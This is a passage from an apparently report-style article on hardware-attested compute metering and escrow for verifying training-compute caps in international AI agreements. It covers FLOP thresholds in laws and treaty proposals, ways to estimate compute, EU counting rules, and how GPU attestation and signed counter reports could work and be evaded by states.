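# Hardware-attested compute metering and escrow for verifying compute limits in international AI agreements

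## Compute thresholds and why they are hard to verify

Hardware-attested compute metering is a proposed way to check compliance with international limits on AI training. Training chips, or devices attached to them, would record how much computation they did and sign the record with secret keys inside the hardware, so that a foreign government could rely on the record without trusting the chips' owner. Metering would be paired with escrow, in which one or more outside parties would hold something of value and release it only on agreed conditions. Nobody has built a complete system of this kind, and its parts come from separate research proposals and commercial products.

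Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree that neither will carry out a training run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is about what 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips do in a month. A year later, A announces that its largest run used 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. B must then decide what evidence it would need to believe that figure.

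B would want evidence that the run was no larger than A declared, and that A did not use its data centres for a second, unannounced run during the quiet months. It would also want some assurance that A has no data centres that B doesn't know about. A will not hand over the model, the training data or the code, because the two states are competing over them. A has the same questions about B.

### Why the limit is on compute

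Governments worry about what an AI system can do, and compute is only a proxy for that. The case for using it anyway is that the other main ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, are harder to control because anyone can copy them in seconds. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI*, written by independent scientists, lists the physical properties that make compute different. It is detectable, because large-scale training needs big clusters of chips in big buildings. It is excludable, because a state can withhold chips, unlike ideas. It is also quantifiable, because inspectors can count devices, memory and operations per second.

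The board adds that frontier AI requires compute, that the amount used in training has doubled about every six months for a decade, and that a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes around 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Production is also concentrated further up the supply chain. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need and that one firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

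*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) considers accounting for electricity instead, but rejects this because electricity has so many other uses. A verifier would have to account for the power used by every aluminium smelter, for example. The paper also rejects accounting for algorithms and stored data because they take up so little space. Tracking them would mean searching for devices small enough to fit in a pocket. AI accelerators, the chips built for AI calculations, are bulky and expensive and have few other uses, so counting their work intrudes less on other activities.

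Excludability also makes compute politically contentious, since some countries already use export controls to keep chips from others. And a limit on FLOP can be fully obeyed and still fail to serve its purpose. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verifying "fewer than X operations" doesn't establish whether X was the right number. Algorithms also improve every year, so the same capability takes less compute. A fixed cap therefore protects less over time, while a falling cap covers ever smaller clusters. Baker and colleagues conclude that no regime of this sort can hold back a given capability forever. It could, however, monitor the newest systems while governments prepare defences against them.

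### Thresholds in law and in treaty proposals

Several laws already use compute thresholds. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same figure. Developers may exceed any of these thresholds, but they take on extra duties by doing so.

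Treaty proposals go further and would ban training above a stated amount of compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) sets the lowest limit, at 10²⁴ FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) sets it at 10²⁵ FLOP, while *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) both set it at 10²⁷ FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten collected these values, along with the lower levels at which licensing or monitoring would begin.

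| Proposal | Training run: banned above | Training run: licensed or monitored above | Speed of a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | monitored above 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | no value | no value |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | licensed above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, banned above 10¹⁹ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | licensed above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, banned above 10²⁰ |

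Scher and colleagues set a separate cap of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, the further training of an existing model. The limits on operations per second in the last column restrict how fast anyone could exceed the caps on total operations, which gives others more time to notice. The ban in *A Narrow Path* begins at about 10,000 H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

The bans' compute thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand, which matters for verification at least as much as for policy. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy a million H100s for about a month, while a run of 10²⁴ would need only a thousand for the same time. A thousand chips are far easier to overlook. The lowest ban is also set at a tenth of the threshold above which the EU only asks for extra care.

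None of the steps the United States and China have announced so far limits compute. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI safety in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, as Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. In September they agreed on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, though Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails. By November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected a new bilateral dialogue to cover methods for testing models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the two leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Their next meeting is due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed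 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Research on verification is somewhat ahead of the diplomacy. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published five days after the Shenzhen meeting, examines how the two countries could turn AI governance goals into claims that each can check. It stresses that some of the available mechanisms are more mature than others.

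### Why declarations and inspectors fall short

Current laws rely on self-reporting, in which developers document their systems and report to the regulator. The UN Scientific Advisory Board observes that self-reporting does not replace outside verification, even domestically. A government can back up domestic reports by demanding documents, fining companies, or listening to employees who come forward, but State B can do little of this on State A's territory.

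The incentives are also worse for states than for companies. A company that under-reports risks a penalty, whereas a state that honours a cap while its rival secretly breaks it risks falling behind in a technology both regard as a matter of national security. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both gain by cooperating but each fears that the other will cheat. If a state cannot tell whether its rival's declaration is true, the declaration gives it no reason for restraint, and the agreement probably never comes about. Verification can change that. Harack and colleagues cite the late Cold War, when new methods for verifying missiles widened the range of deals governments could consider and eventually made possible the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987.

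B can gather evidence on its own. Satellites find large data centres, but Baker and colleagues describe "a large leap from locating a data center to determining how it is used". B could test the AI products that A's companies sell, but would learn nothing about systems that A keeps for its own use. Spies and hackers sometimes get into a rival's data centres. Harack and colleagues doubt that they can do so reliably enough, and for long enough, to follow all the computations there.

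Arms control has traditionally relied on inspectors, which works well when the forbidden thing is an object, such as a missile in a silo. A compute cap forbids one use of hardware that is otherwise legal. The same AI accelerators could answer customers' questions one day and train a forbidden model the next, with no physical change for an inspector to see. An inspector who asks what is running has to rely on what the host's own software displays.

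An inspector with enough access to a chip's memory to confirm what it is computing can also copy the model. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, because the openness that would demonstrate a state's compliance is also what the state believes would make it less safe. The inspector cannot settle the matter by examining the chip itself either, because the known techniques for checking the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip would destroy it.

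Inspectors can still count chips, look for signs of tampering, and confirm that a hall is switched off, and seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include them on site. It is harder for them to check a host's claim that the work running in a hall is permitted.

Experts disagree on how soon better evidence could be available. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computations are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. The UN board gathered estimates for verification through hardware that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Agreement among the more optimistic papers is limited evidence because the field is small. Miles Brundage co-wrote both the Baker and the Harack reports, and both reports' lead authors took part in the roundtable behind the UN brief.

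### What the verifier has to establish

Baker and colleagues borrow two terms from computer security. The *prover* is the party whose hardware is being examined and who wants to show that it has kept the rules, and the *verifier* is the party that wants assurance of this. The prover may be a company or a whole government. In a treaty between states A and B, each state is both prover and verifier.

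The process starts with declarations. The prover reports, confidentially, which large clusters it has and what they have been doing. Baker and colleagues then divide the verifier's job into four goals, adapted from a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear material:

- **Declared uses are accurate.** A says that a run used 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Did it?
- **Declared uses are compliant.** An honest declaration can still describe a breach. For a plain FLOP cap this takes one comparison of two numbers; for a rule about dangerous capabilities it takes a whole programme of tests.
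- **Declared clusters have no hidden uses.** The runs that A reported should add up to all the work its known chips could have done. If they fall well short, A has something to explain.
- **No clusters are hidden.** A's list of data centres should be complete.

If all four hold, A cannot have broken the rule on a large scale, meaning with thousands of advanced chips running for several months. Baker and colleagues do not claim to detect smaller violations.

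A cheat needs to defeat only one of the goals and will pick the easiest. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the chance of catching a violation as roughly the chance at the weakest point:

P(detection) ≈ min(p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄)

As an illustration with invented numbers, if a verifier would catch 95% of false declarations, 99% of non-compliant declarations, 90% of hidden uses and 40% of hidden clusters, the regime as a whole would catch about 40% of careful cheats, because they would choose to hide a cluster. A better meter that raised the detection rate for hidden uses from 90% to 99% would not change that overall figure. Compute metering helps detect false declarations and hidden uses, but it does little to detect hidden clusters, because verifiers cannot read meters in clusters they don't know about.

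The approximation also does not account for violations split between declared and secret clusters. Under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, A might hide 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of work in its declared clusters and another 6 × 10²⁵ in a secret one. Each part is below the cap, but the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶. Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin, such as setting the alarm for each goal at half the overall limit, which here would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

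### Fixing a record without revealing it

Much of what follows depends on a few cryptographic tools. Suppose, for example, that A's log for March records 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A wants to keep this figure secret from B for now, while B wants to prevent A from changing it later.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file. A public formula such as SHA-256 turns a file of practically any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single digit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. So A sends B the hash of the March log and keeps the log. If B asks for a check in June, A produces the log, and B hashes it and compares the two strings. If A had changed the figure in April, the strings would not match.

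A log this short is easy to guess, and B could hash every plausible figure until one matched. A therefore adds a long random number r to the log m and sends B the hash of both, c = H(r, m). The string c is a *commitment*, which fixes the record now without revealing it. A discloses r and m later.

A *digital signature* shows where a message came from. The signer has two linked keys, a secret one that produces signatures and a public one that anyone can use to check them. If a chip has its own secret key and signs c, B can confirm that the message came from that chip and that nobody altered it on the way, as long as nobody has extracted the secret key.

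Neither tool ensures that a record is true. If A wrote down a false figure on 31 March, the commitment preserves that false figure. The proposals therefore call for the count to come from hardware that A cannot easily manipulate, and they discuss at length who makes and checks that hardware.

B also needs to know that the log will still exist in June, and that any breach it shows will have consequences. Escrow could help with both. Its possible contents fall into three groups: records, which the verifier can have checked later; operating licences and decryption keys, without which chips or models stop working; and assets, which a state would forfeit after a breach. This grouping is the report's own, and few of the proposals use the word "escrow". Records help to establish what happened, and withholding a licence can stop a run before it finishes. Forfeiting an asset only penalises the breach.

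## Measuring compute against a threshold

A declared figure such as 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP is usually an estimate. Developers calculate it either from the hardware they used or from the model they trained, and a verifier can use one method to check the other.

### Two ways to estimate a training run

The hardware-based estimate multiplies four quantities:

C = N × H × L × U

Training compute in FLOP is the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each chip in FLOP/s, the length of the run in seconds, and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how the Commission interprets the AI Act, apply this formula to a language model that took 370,000 H100-hours to train. With a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the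 training compute is 370,000 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5, or about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP. If the number of chips changes during a run, the developer calculates the compute for each period separately and adds up the results.

Utilisation is below 100% because parts of a chip spend time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier calculation to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the usual range for language models as 20% to 60%.

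The parameter-based estimate needs no information about chips:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of active parameters, meaning the adjustable numbers that the model uses to process each token (a word or piece of a word). D is the number of tokens in training. The factor of six comes from the two steps of training. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2P operations per token. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many, or 4P, for a total of 6P. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and P includes only those.

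The formula leaves out some work that grows with the length of the texts. Erben and colleagues estimated the effect of this omission for Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A detailed calculation, which allows for the roughly 5% of training that used very long texts, gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, about 6% more. Both figures are calculated from the model's design, so the comparison supports using the formula but isn't evidence of what Meta's chips did.

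Comparing the hardware-based figure with the parameter-based one is a better test of that. For 23 models in a database kept by the research group Epoch AI, the two figures differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Earlier work that Erben and colleagues cite found a difference of at most a factor of two, even when researchers had to guess some inputs. The developers of those models had no treaty to evade, however, so a state trying to mislead could produce larger gaps.

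Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it is simple, works for any training method, and reveals less. The parameter method requires the model's architecture and dataset size, which developers guard closely and a rival state would be even less willing to share. The hardware method's main weakness is that it gives only a total and cannot show which operations served which purpose. It also misses computation on other people's hardware, such as when the developer queries a model over the internet.

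Under this proposal, developers would still report both estimates, since a wide gap could point to an error or an undercount. A regulator would then compare the threshold with the geometric mean of the two, which is the square root of their product. This would be risky between rivals because a low estimate could hide a breach. Suppose A's chips performed 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and A reported a parameter-based figure of 6 × 10²⁵. The two figures differ by a factor of two, which is within the range of honest disagreement, but their mean is 8.5 × 10²⁵, so A appears to have respected a cap of 10²⁶.

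### A worked example with 20,000 chips

Suppose A has a data centre with 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, close to that of an H100 working with 16-bit numbers. Together they can do 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. At peak speed they would reach a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP in 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. At 40% utilisation they would need about 145 days.

| Utilisation | Days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Chip-hours used by then | Compute after 58 days |
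|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 58 | 28 million | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 60% | 96 | 46 million | 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 40% | 145 | 69 million | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 20% | 289 | 139 million | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

A chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing. This makes chip-hours an obvious thing to meter. But a meter that records only chip-hours measures N × L, so B has to assume values for H and U.

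If B assumes that the chips always run at peak speed, it will raise the alarm at 28 million chip-hours and miss no breach. But an honest A running at 40% of peak speed would then have to stop at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than half of what the agreement allows. If B assumes 40% instead, it won't raise the alarm until 69 million chip-hours. A could then improve its software to reach 60%, pass the cap on day 96, and have done 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the time B raises the alarm on day 145.

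The peak speed is uncertain too, because it depends on the number format. Chips can store numbers in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and each halving roughly doubles the speed. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 8-bit numbers, so at 40% utilisation A's 20,000 chips would reach the cap in 72 days instead of 145. To be safe against 8-bit training at peak speed, B would have to set its limit at 14 million chip-hours. An honest A using 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation would reach that limit after doing only a fifth of the permitted work. If the meter counted operations instead, B would not have to assume a number format or a utilisation rate.

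### How much error to allow

The European Commission accepts estimates that a developer believes to be accurate to within 30%. It allows this margin partly because developers must make a first estimate before the main training run begins and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold.

A 30% margin of error matters little when crossing the threshold only brings extra duties. It matters more under a ban, because if A declares 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the true figure could be 1.17 × 10²⁶. To be confident that A had stayed under 10²⁶, B would have to question any declaration above about 7.7 × 10²⁵. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, that cutoff would fall to 5 × 10²⁵.

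Baker and colleagues also suggest an alarm at half the cap, but their margin is meant to catch a violation split between declared and secret clusters. Guarding against both this and meter error would require both margins, which would put the alarm at a reported 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a quarter of the cap. More accurate meters would therefore help honest states as well as verifiers, because those states could work closer to the limit without setting off the alarm.

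Erben and colleagues would also let developers leave out minor activities that together make up less than 20% of training compute. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, that allowance is just under 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or twice the EU's threshold. A regulator who needs only an order-of-magnitude estimate can accept this, but a rival state could deliberately use the whole allowance.

### Which operations count

Neither formula specifies what counts as "training". The Commission's guidelines give the most detailed official answer so far. They are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026).

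As a general rule, the European Commission counts all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. It then deals with particular cases:

| Activity | Counts towards the EU total? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, and later training by the same developer | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that stays private, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights go into this one | Yes |
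| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Experiments that help only by teaching the researchers something | No |
| Training a reward model, or the parent model in distillation | No |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | No |

A developer can apply these rules from its own records, but a counter inside a chip would also register most of the excluded work, such as recomputation. During the forward pass, a model produces intermediate results, called activations, that it needs again in the backward pass. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and calculate them a second time. NVIDIA's documentation page *Activation Recompute* describes options that range from repeating selected parts of a layer to repeating whole layers. Repeating the entire forward pass would add 2P operations per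 token to the usual 6P, an increase of one third. A run that A honestly declared as 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP under the EU's rules could then register as 1.2 × 10²⁶ on the meter.

An agreement could avoid this dispute by counting every operation the chips perform and setting a somewhat higher cap. Alternatively, A could claim deductions and prove each one, but this would reveal more about its methods. Erben and colleagues advise against excluding particular techniques, because measurements of chip use cannot separate two processes that share a chip.

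**Number formats.** The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their floating-point precision. This is reasonable for the common formats, since Erben and colleagues report that a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. The rule is harder to apply to more extreme formats. BitNet, an experimental design, stores each weight in a single bit and replaces most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the factor of six in the parameter formula could fall to 0.16 for such models, but they derive this from the energy saved, not from a count of operations. If each addition counts as one operation, the total hardly falls. The two methods give totals that differ by a factor of about 38. A treaty that limited only "floating-point" operations might not cover integer arithmetic at all.

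**Synthetic data and reinforcement learning.** If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100. It has no explicit rule for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training reinforces the successful attempts, but by the same reasoning, the compute used for failed attempts would also count.

Leaving out the compute used to generate training data would change the total a great deal. Generating a token takes one forward pass, or about 2P operations. If a model generates ten tokens for each one it later trains on, generation takes 20P operations and training 6P, so the formula 6 × P × D would cover less than a quarter of the work. Erben and colleagues give the more extreme case of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move and only 10¹¹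 to train on it. They would count the search because it produced training data that depended on the model's current state. A chip counter could not apply this rule alone, because generating training data involves the same kind of calculation as answering customers' questions.

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "parent". *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge et al., 2025) describes this as a popular way to seek the performance of a heavily trained small model with less training compute. Under the EU's rules, the parent's training does not count towards the student's total. A developer could therefore train a parent and a student with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, and both would be legal under a cap of 10²⁶. The parent might also predate the agreement or come from a country outside it.

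Counting the parent's training compute toward the student's total would also cause problems. Even a tiny student of a very large model would exceed the cap, and a developer that used another company's model might not know how much compute went into it. Erben and colleagues would count the compute that the parent uses to help train the student, but not the compute used to train the parent. A meter on A's chips probably couldn't support a broader count.

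New techniques will keep raising questions of this kind. The Commission can revise its list of exclusions by itself, and it also has the power to adjust the threshold. But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 it had not committed to updating the 10²⁵ figure, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. Two rival states would have to negotiate every change, so their agreement would need a default for techniques it doesn't mention. The safer default is to count them until both sides agree to exempt them.

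### Whether the cap covers a run, a model, an owner or a period

A cap on each training run is the easiest to evade. A could stop after 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, save the weights, and start a "new" run from them with another 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The EU's threshold applies to a *model*, which closes this gap. The European Commission treats everything the developer does to a model from the start of the main pre-training run as part of one lifecycle, so later fine-tuning adds to the total. As a rule of thumb, another company becomes responsible for a model it modifies only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If a treaty copied that rule, one company in State A could train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and hand it to another, which could add 2.9 × 10²⁵. The total would be 1.19 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but neither company would have exceeded its limit. To prevent this, the treaty would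 have to count a model's earlier training compute toward the limit of any company that continued training it. The separate cap on post-training that Scher and colleagues propose would also limit such additions.

The guidelines contain no explicit rule for runs split across sites, though a total for each model logically includes work done at every site. If A trains one model in two halls of 10,000 chips, each hall's meter may show only 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and B needs a way to tell that both figures are for the same model. The total can also be too high if two chips working together count the same operation.

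A limit on everything an owner does in a given period would avoid these attribution questions, because B would only have to add up the meter readings. However, the total would include ordinary commercial use. At 40% utilisation, A's 20,000 chips do about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. An annual limit of 10²⁶ would leave them idle for more than half the year, while a limit of 2.5 × 10²⁶ would allow normal use but also let A use the whole allowance for a single forbidden run. An annual total is therefore useful mainly for checking that the declared workloads sum to the metered total, and a cap on large models still requires evidence of which operations went into which model.

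### Limiting speed instead of total compute

An agreement could also limit installed speed, which is N × H in the hardware formula. B could check this by counting chips, including any switched off, without knowing their utilisation. The United States used such a measure in Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which required reports on clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second and linked by networks faster than 100 gigabits per second, as Ansari describes. The government revoked the order in January 2025. A cluster at that threshold, with 100,000 of the chips in the example, could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 12 days at peak speed or 29 days at 40% utilisation.

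A's 20,000 chips would exceed the speed limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s in *A Narrow Path* and would need a licence under Aguirre's proposal. Cutting the cluster to 10,000 chips would satisfy the stricter limit, but A could still complete the run. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take twice as long, about 289 days at 40% utilisation.

How far a speed limit can replace a cap on total compute depends on how long developers are willing to train. Erben and colleagues report that leading models usually take two to four months to train, and that researchers think runs longer than a year are unlikely. If a year were the maximum, a limit of about 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or roughly 5,300 chips, would keep a run at 60% utilisation below 10²⁶ FLOP. But a state determined to pass the cap might train for longer than a company with competitors would, and training with 8-bit numbers would halve the time needed to reach it.

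Companies could work within a limit this low by serving their customers from many smaller sites. But A could keep ten halls of 5,000 chips, each within the limit, and connect them for one training run. The agreement would have to define how fast a connection between two halls must be for them to count as one cluster, and B would have to inspect the network as well as the chips. A cap on total FLOP would cover such a run however A connected the halls, as long as B could trust the readings from all ten.

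## How hardware attestation works

An attestation is a signed statement by a piece of hardware about its identity and the software it is running. The signature depends on a secret key built into the chip. Engineers call the part of the chip that holds this key the *root of trust* because every statement the chip signs depends on it.

The commercial reason for attestation is cloud computing. A hospital that rents chips from a cloud company may not want the company to read its patients' records. It can use a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to read or alter. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware in current servers encrypts the customer's memory with keys that the cloud company's software never has. It also signs a measurement of the software loaded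 at launch, and the customer can check this measurement before sending any data. Nvidia and other chipmakers sell this as "confidential computing".

The hospital wants the check to work because its own data is at stake. A treaty would use the same technology in A's data centre, where A owns the chips and chooses the software they run, so nobody inside the building is acting on B's behalf.

### One attestation from start to finish

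Suppose B wants to check a single H100 in A's data centre. Nvidia has not published the full design of its attestation system. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed public account in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They intercepted messages between the chip and its driver (the software that operates the chip) and compared them with Nvidia's patents and white papers.

At the factory, Nvidia burns a secret key into fuses on each H100 chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the chip never exposes the secret key to software, firmware or the host computer. A device or program built to imitate an H100 would therefore have no certified key and could not pass as one. The key also distinguishes each H100 from every other.

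When the chip starts up, it checks Nvidia's signature on each piece of firmware (the built-in software that runs a device) before running it, a process called *secure boot*. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the hardware then blocks any change to the loaded firmware until the next reset. This stops A from installing its own firmware to misreport what the chip is doing. But B can't tell from secure boot alone which of Nvidia's many firmware releases is running, and an older one may have a known flaw.

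The chip therefore also hashes its firmware and configuration. The report has room for 64 of these hashes, called measurements. To sign them, the chip derives an attestation key from its fused secret and some of the firmware measurements, and the original key certifies this new key. Different firmware leads to a different attestation key, so a modified version could not sign reports with the approved version's key.

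B now sends the chip a *nonce*, a random number that B has never used before. The chip signs a report containing the nonce and the measurements. Without the nonce, A could save a good report in January, change the firmware in February and send B the January report in March.

When the report arrives, B checks the signature and then follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to Nvidia's root certificate. A's driver supplies the upper part of this chain and could supply a forged root, so B has to use its own copy of the root certificate. B also checks through Nvidia's online service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates. Finally, B compares the measurements with the signed reference values that Nvidia publishes for each firmware and driver release. If any measurement differs from its reference value, the chip is not in an approved state.

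In the setup Gu and colleagues studied, the program that does this checking runs inside the customer's own virtual machine. In the treaty case that machine belongs to A, so B would have to obtain the raw report and check it on its own computers. Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* also describes a cloud service that does the comparison and returns a signed result, but B would then have to trust Nvidia's result. B could get the reference values without the service, since anyone can download them, according to a wiki page of the IETF, an internet standards body, but it would still need Nvidia for the revocation check.

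The reference values also show only that Nvidia released the firmware, so A and B would need a shorter list of releases that both had examined and that contained an accurate counter.

### Adding a FLOP count to the report

Current attestation reports do not show how much computation a chip has done. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the fields in a check's result, including the chip's model and unique identifier, the firmware and driver versions, whether secure boot is on, whether debugging tools are on, and whether the nonce matches. No field gives a number of operations or a period of time.

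The H100 has counters that track floating-point operations, as Ansari notes, and programmers use such counters to tune their software. But Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that Nvidia disables performance counters in full confidential mode because an attacker could use them to infer what a customer is computing. A developer mode keeps the encryption and unlocks the counters, but the readings go to the programmer's tools, not into the signed report. A weekly total would reveal far less than the detailed readings programmers use, so a treaty meter could probably report one without exposing what a customer is computing.

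Assuming a counter that A can't manipulate, the chip could include its reading in the report. The following format is an illustration built from standard cryptographic techniques, not a published design. In its report number i, the chip would sign

Rᵢ = (ID, i, nᵢ, M, Fᵢ, H(Rᵢ₋₁))

ID is the chip's identity, nᵢ is B's nonce and M is the set of firmware measurements. Fᵢ is the total number of operations the chip has done since it was made, so it can only rise. The last item is the hash of the previous report. B calculates the work done since that report as Fᵢ − Fᵢ₋₁.

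B also needs to know what period this work covers, which it can determine without trusting a clock inside the chip. If B sends nonce nᵢ at time sᵢ and receives the answer at time rᵢ, the chip must have read its counter between those times. The work in Fᵢ − Fᵢ₋₁ therefore took place between sᵢ₋₁ and rᵢ. If reports are weekly and the chip has a few minutes to answer, the uncertainty about the period is negligible. B can then reject any reading that implies more work than the chip could have done at peak speed in that time.

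Here are four weekly reports from one of the chips in A's hall, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s:

| Report | Counter reading (FLOP) | Work since previous report (FLOP) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.00 × 10²¹ | | |
| 11 | 2.24 × 10²¹ | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 40% |
| 12 | 2.48 × 10²¹ | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 40% |
| 13 | 2.51 × 10²¹ | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 5% |

If all 20,000 chips in the hall did as much computation each week as this one did in the week before report 11, they would perform 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP a week and reach a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 21 weeks.

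If A withholds report 12, B sees the gap in the numbering when report 13 arrives. B can still subtract reading 11 from reading 13, which gives 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the two weeks together, but can't tell how that work was split between them. If A later hands over report 12, B can use the hash in report 13 to confirm that it is the original.

To lower the total, A would have to turn back the counter, forge the signature, or do the work on a chip that does not report.

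### What a valid report does not prove

Even from a valid report that includes a count, B could not tell what the work was for. The measurements cover the software loaded at launch, but not anything A loads into it afterwards, and that software might be a general-purpose package that can either train a model or answer customers' questions. The counter gives only a total for the chip, which is not enough to check a cap on individual models.

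The report can also be trusted only if the keys behind it stay secret. Someone who had copied one of Nvidia's certificate-signing keys could certify chips that don't exist and forge reports that they sat idle for weeks, and B's checks would succeed. Firmware that undercounts would be harder to pass off, because it would need Nvidia's signature on both the firmware and the matching reference values. Even then, it would fail if B accepted only releases that both sides had examined. Nvidia holds all of these keys, which is one reason a state may distrust chips made in a rival's jurisdiction. A could also try to extract the key from a chip in its possession. Nvidia's confidential computing is meant to withstand basic physical attacks, but Nertney and Mandakolathur list sophisticated ones as out of scope.

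Each report covers only the chip that signed it. Nvidia's protections can't prevent the owner from disconnecting a chip, so B needs a register of every chip's identity and has to ask A to explain any missing report. If 400 of the 20,000 chips stopped reporting, they could do about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year at peak speed, or an eighth of the cap. If a chip was never on the register, B would not know that its reports were missing.

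A signature also doesn't show where the chip is. A could pass B's nonce to a genuine chip in another building and relay the answer, so location needs a separate check. Nvidia engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) raised a related problem in a conference talk. When a system has many separately attested parts, the verifier has to know that the parts belong together, or an attacker can substitute one for another.

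NVIDIA says commercial users typically attest a machine once, at start-up. That suits a customer who wants to know whether it's safe to send data. But A could pass the check in the morning and restart the chip in its ordinary mode that afternoon. Gu and colleagues found that the confidential mode is a stored setting that takes effect at the next reset. In ordinary mode, the host's administrators can read and change the chip's control registers, which might include a compute counter's registers. Regular challenges would limit how long A could do this unnoticed, and a treaty could require chips on which the owner cannot turn the protected mode off.

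### Workload certificates

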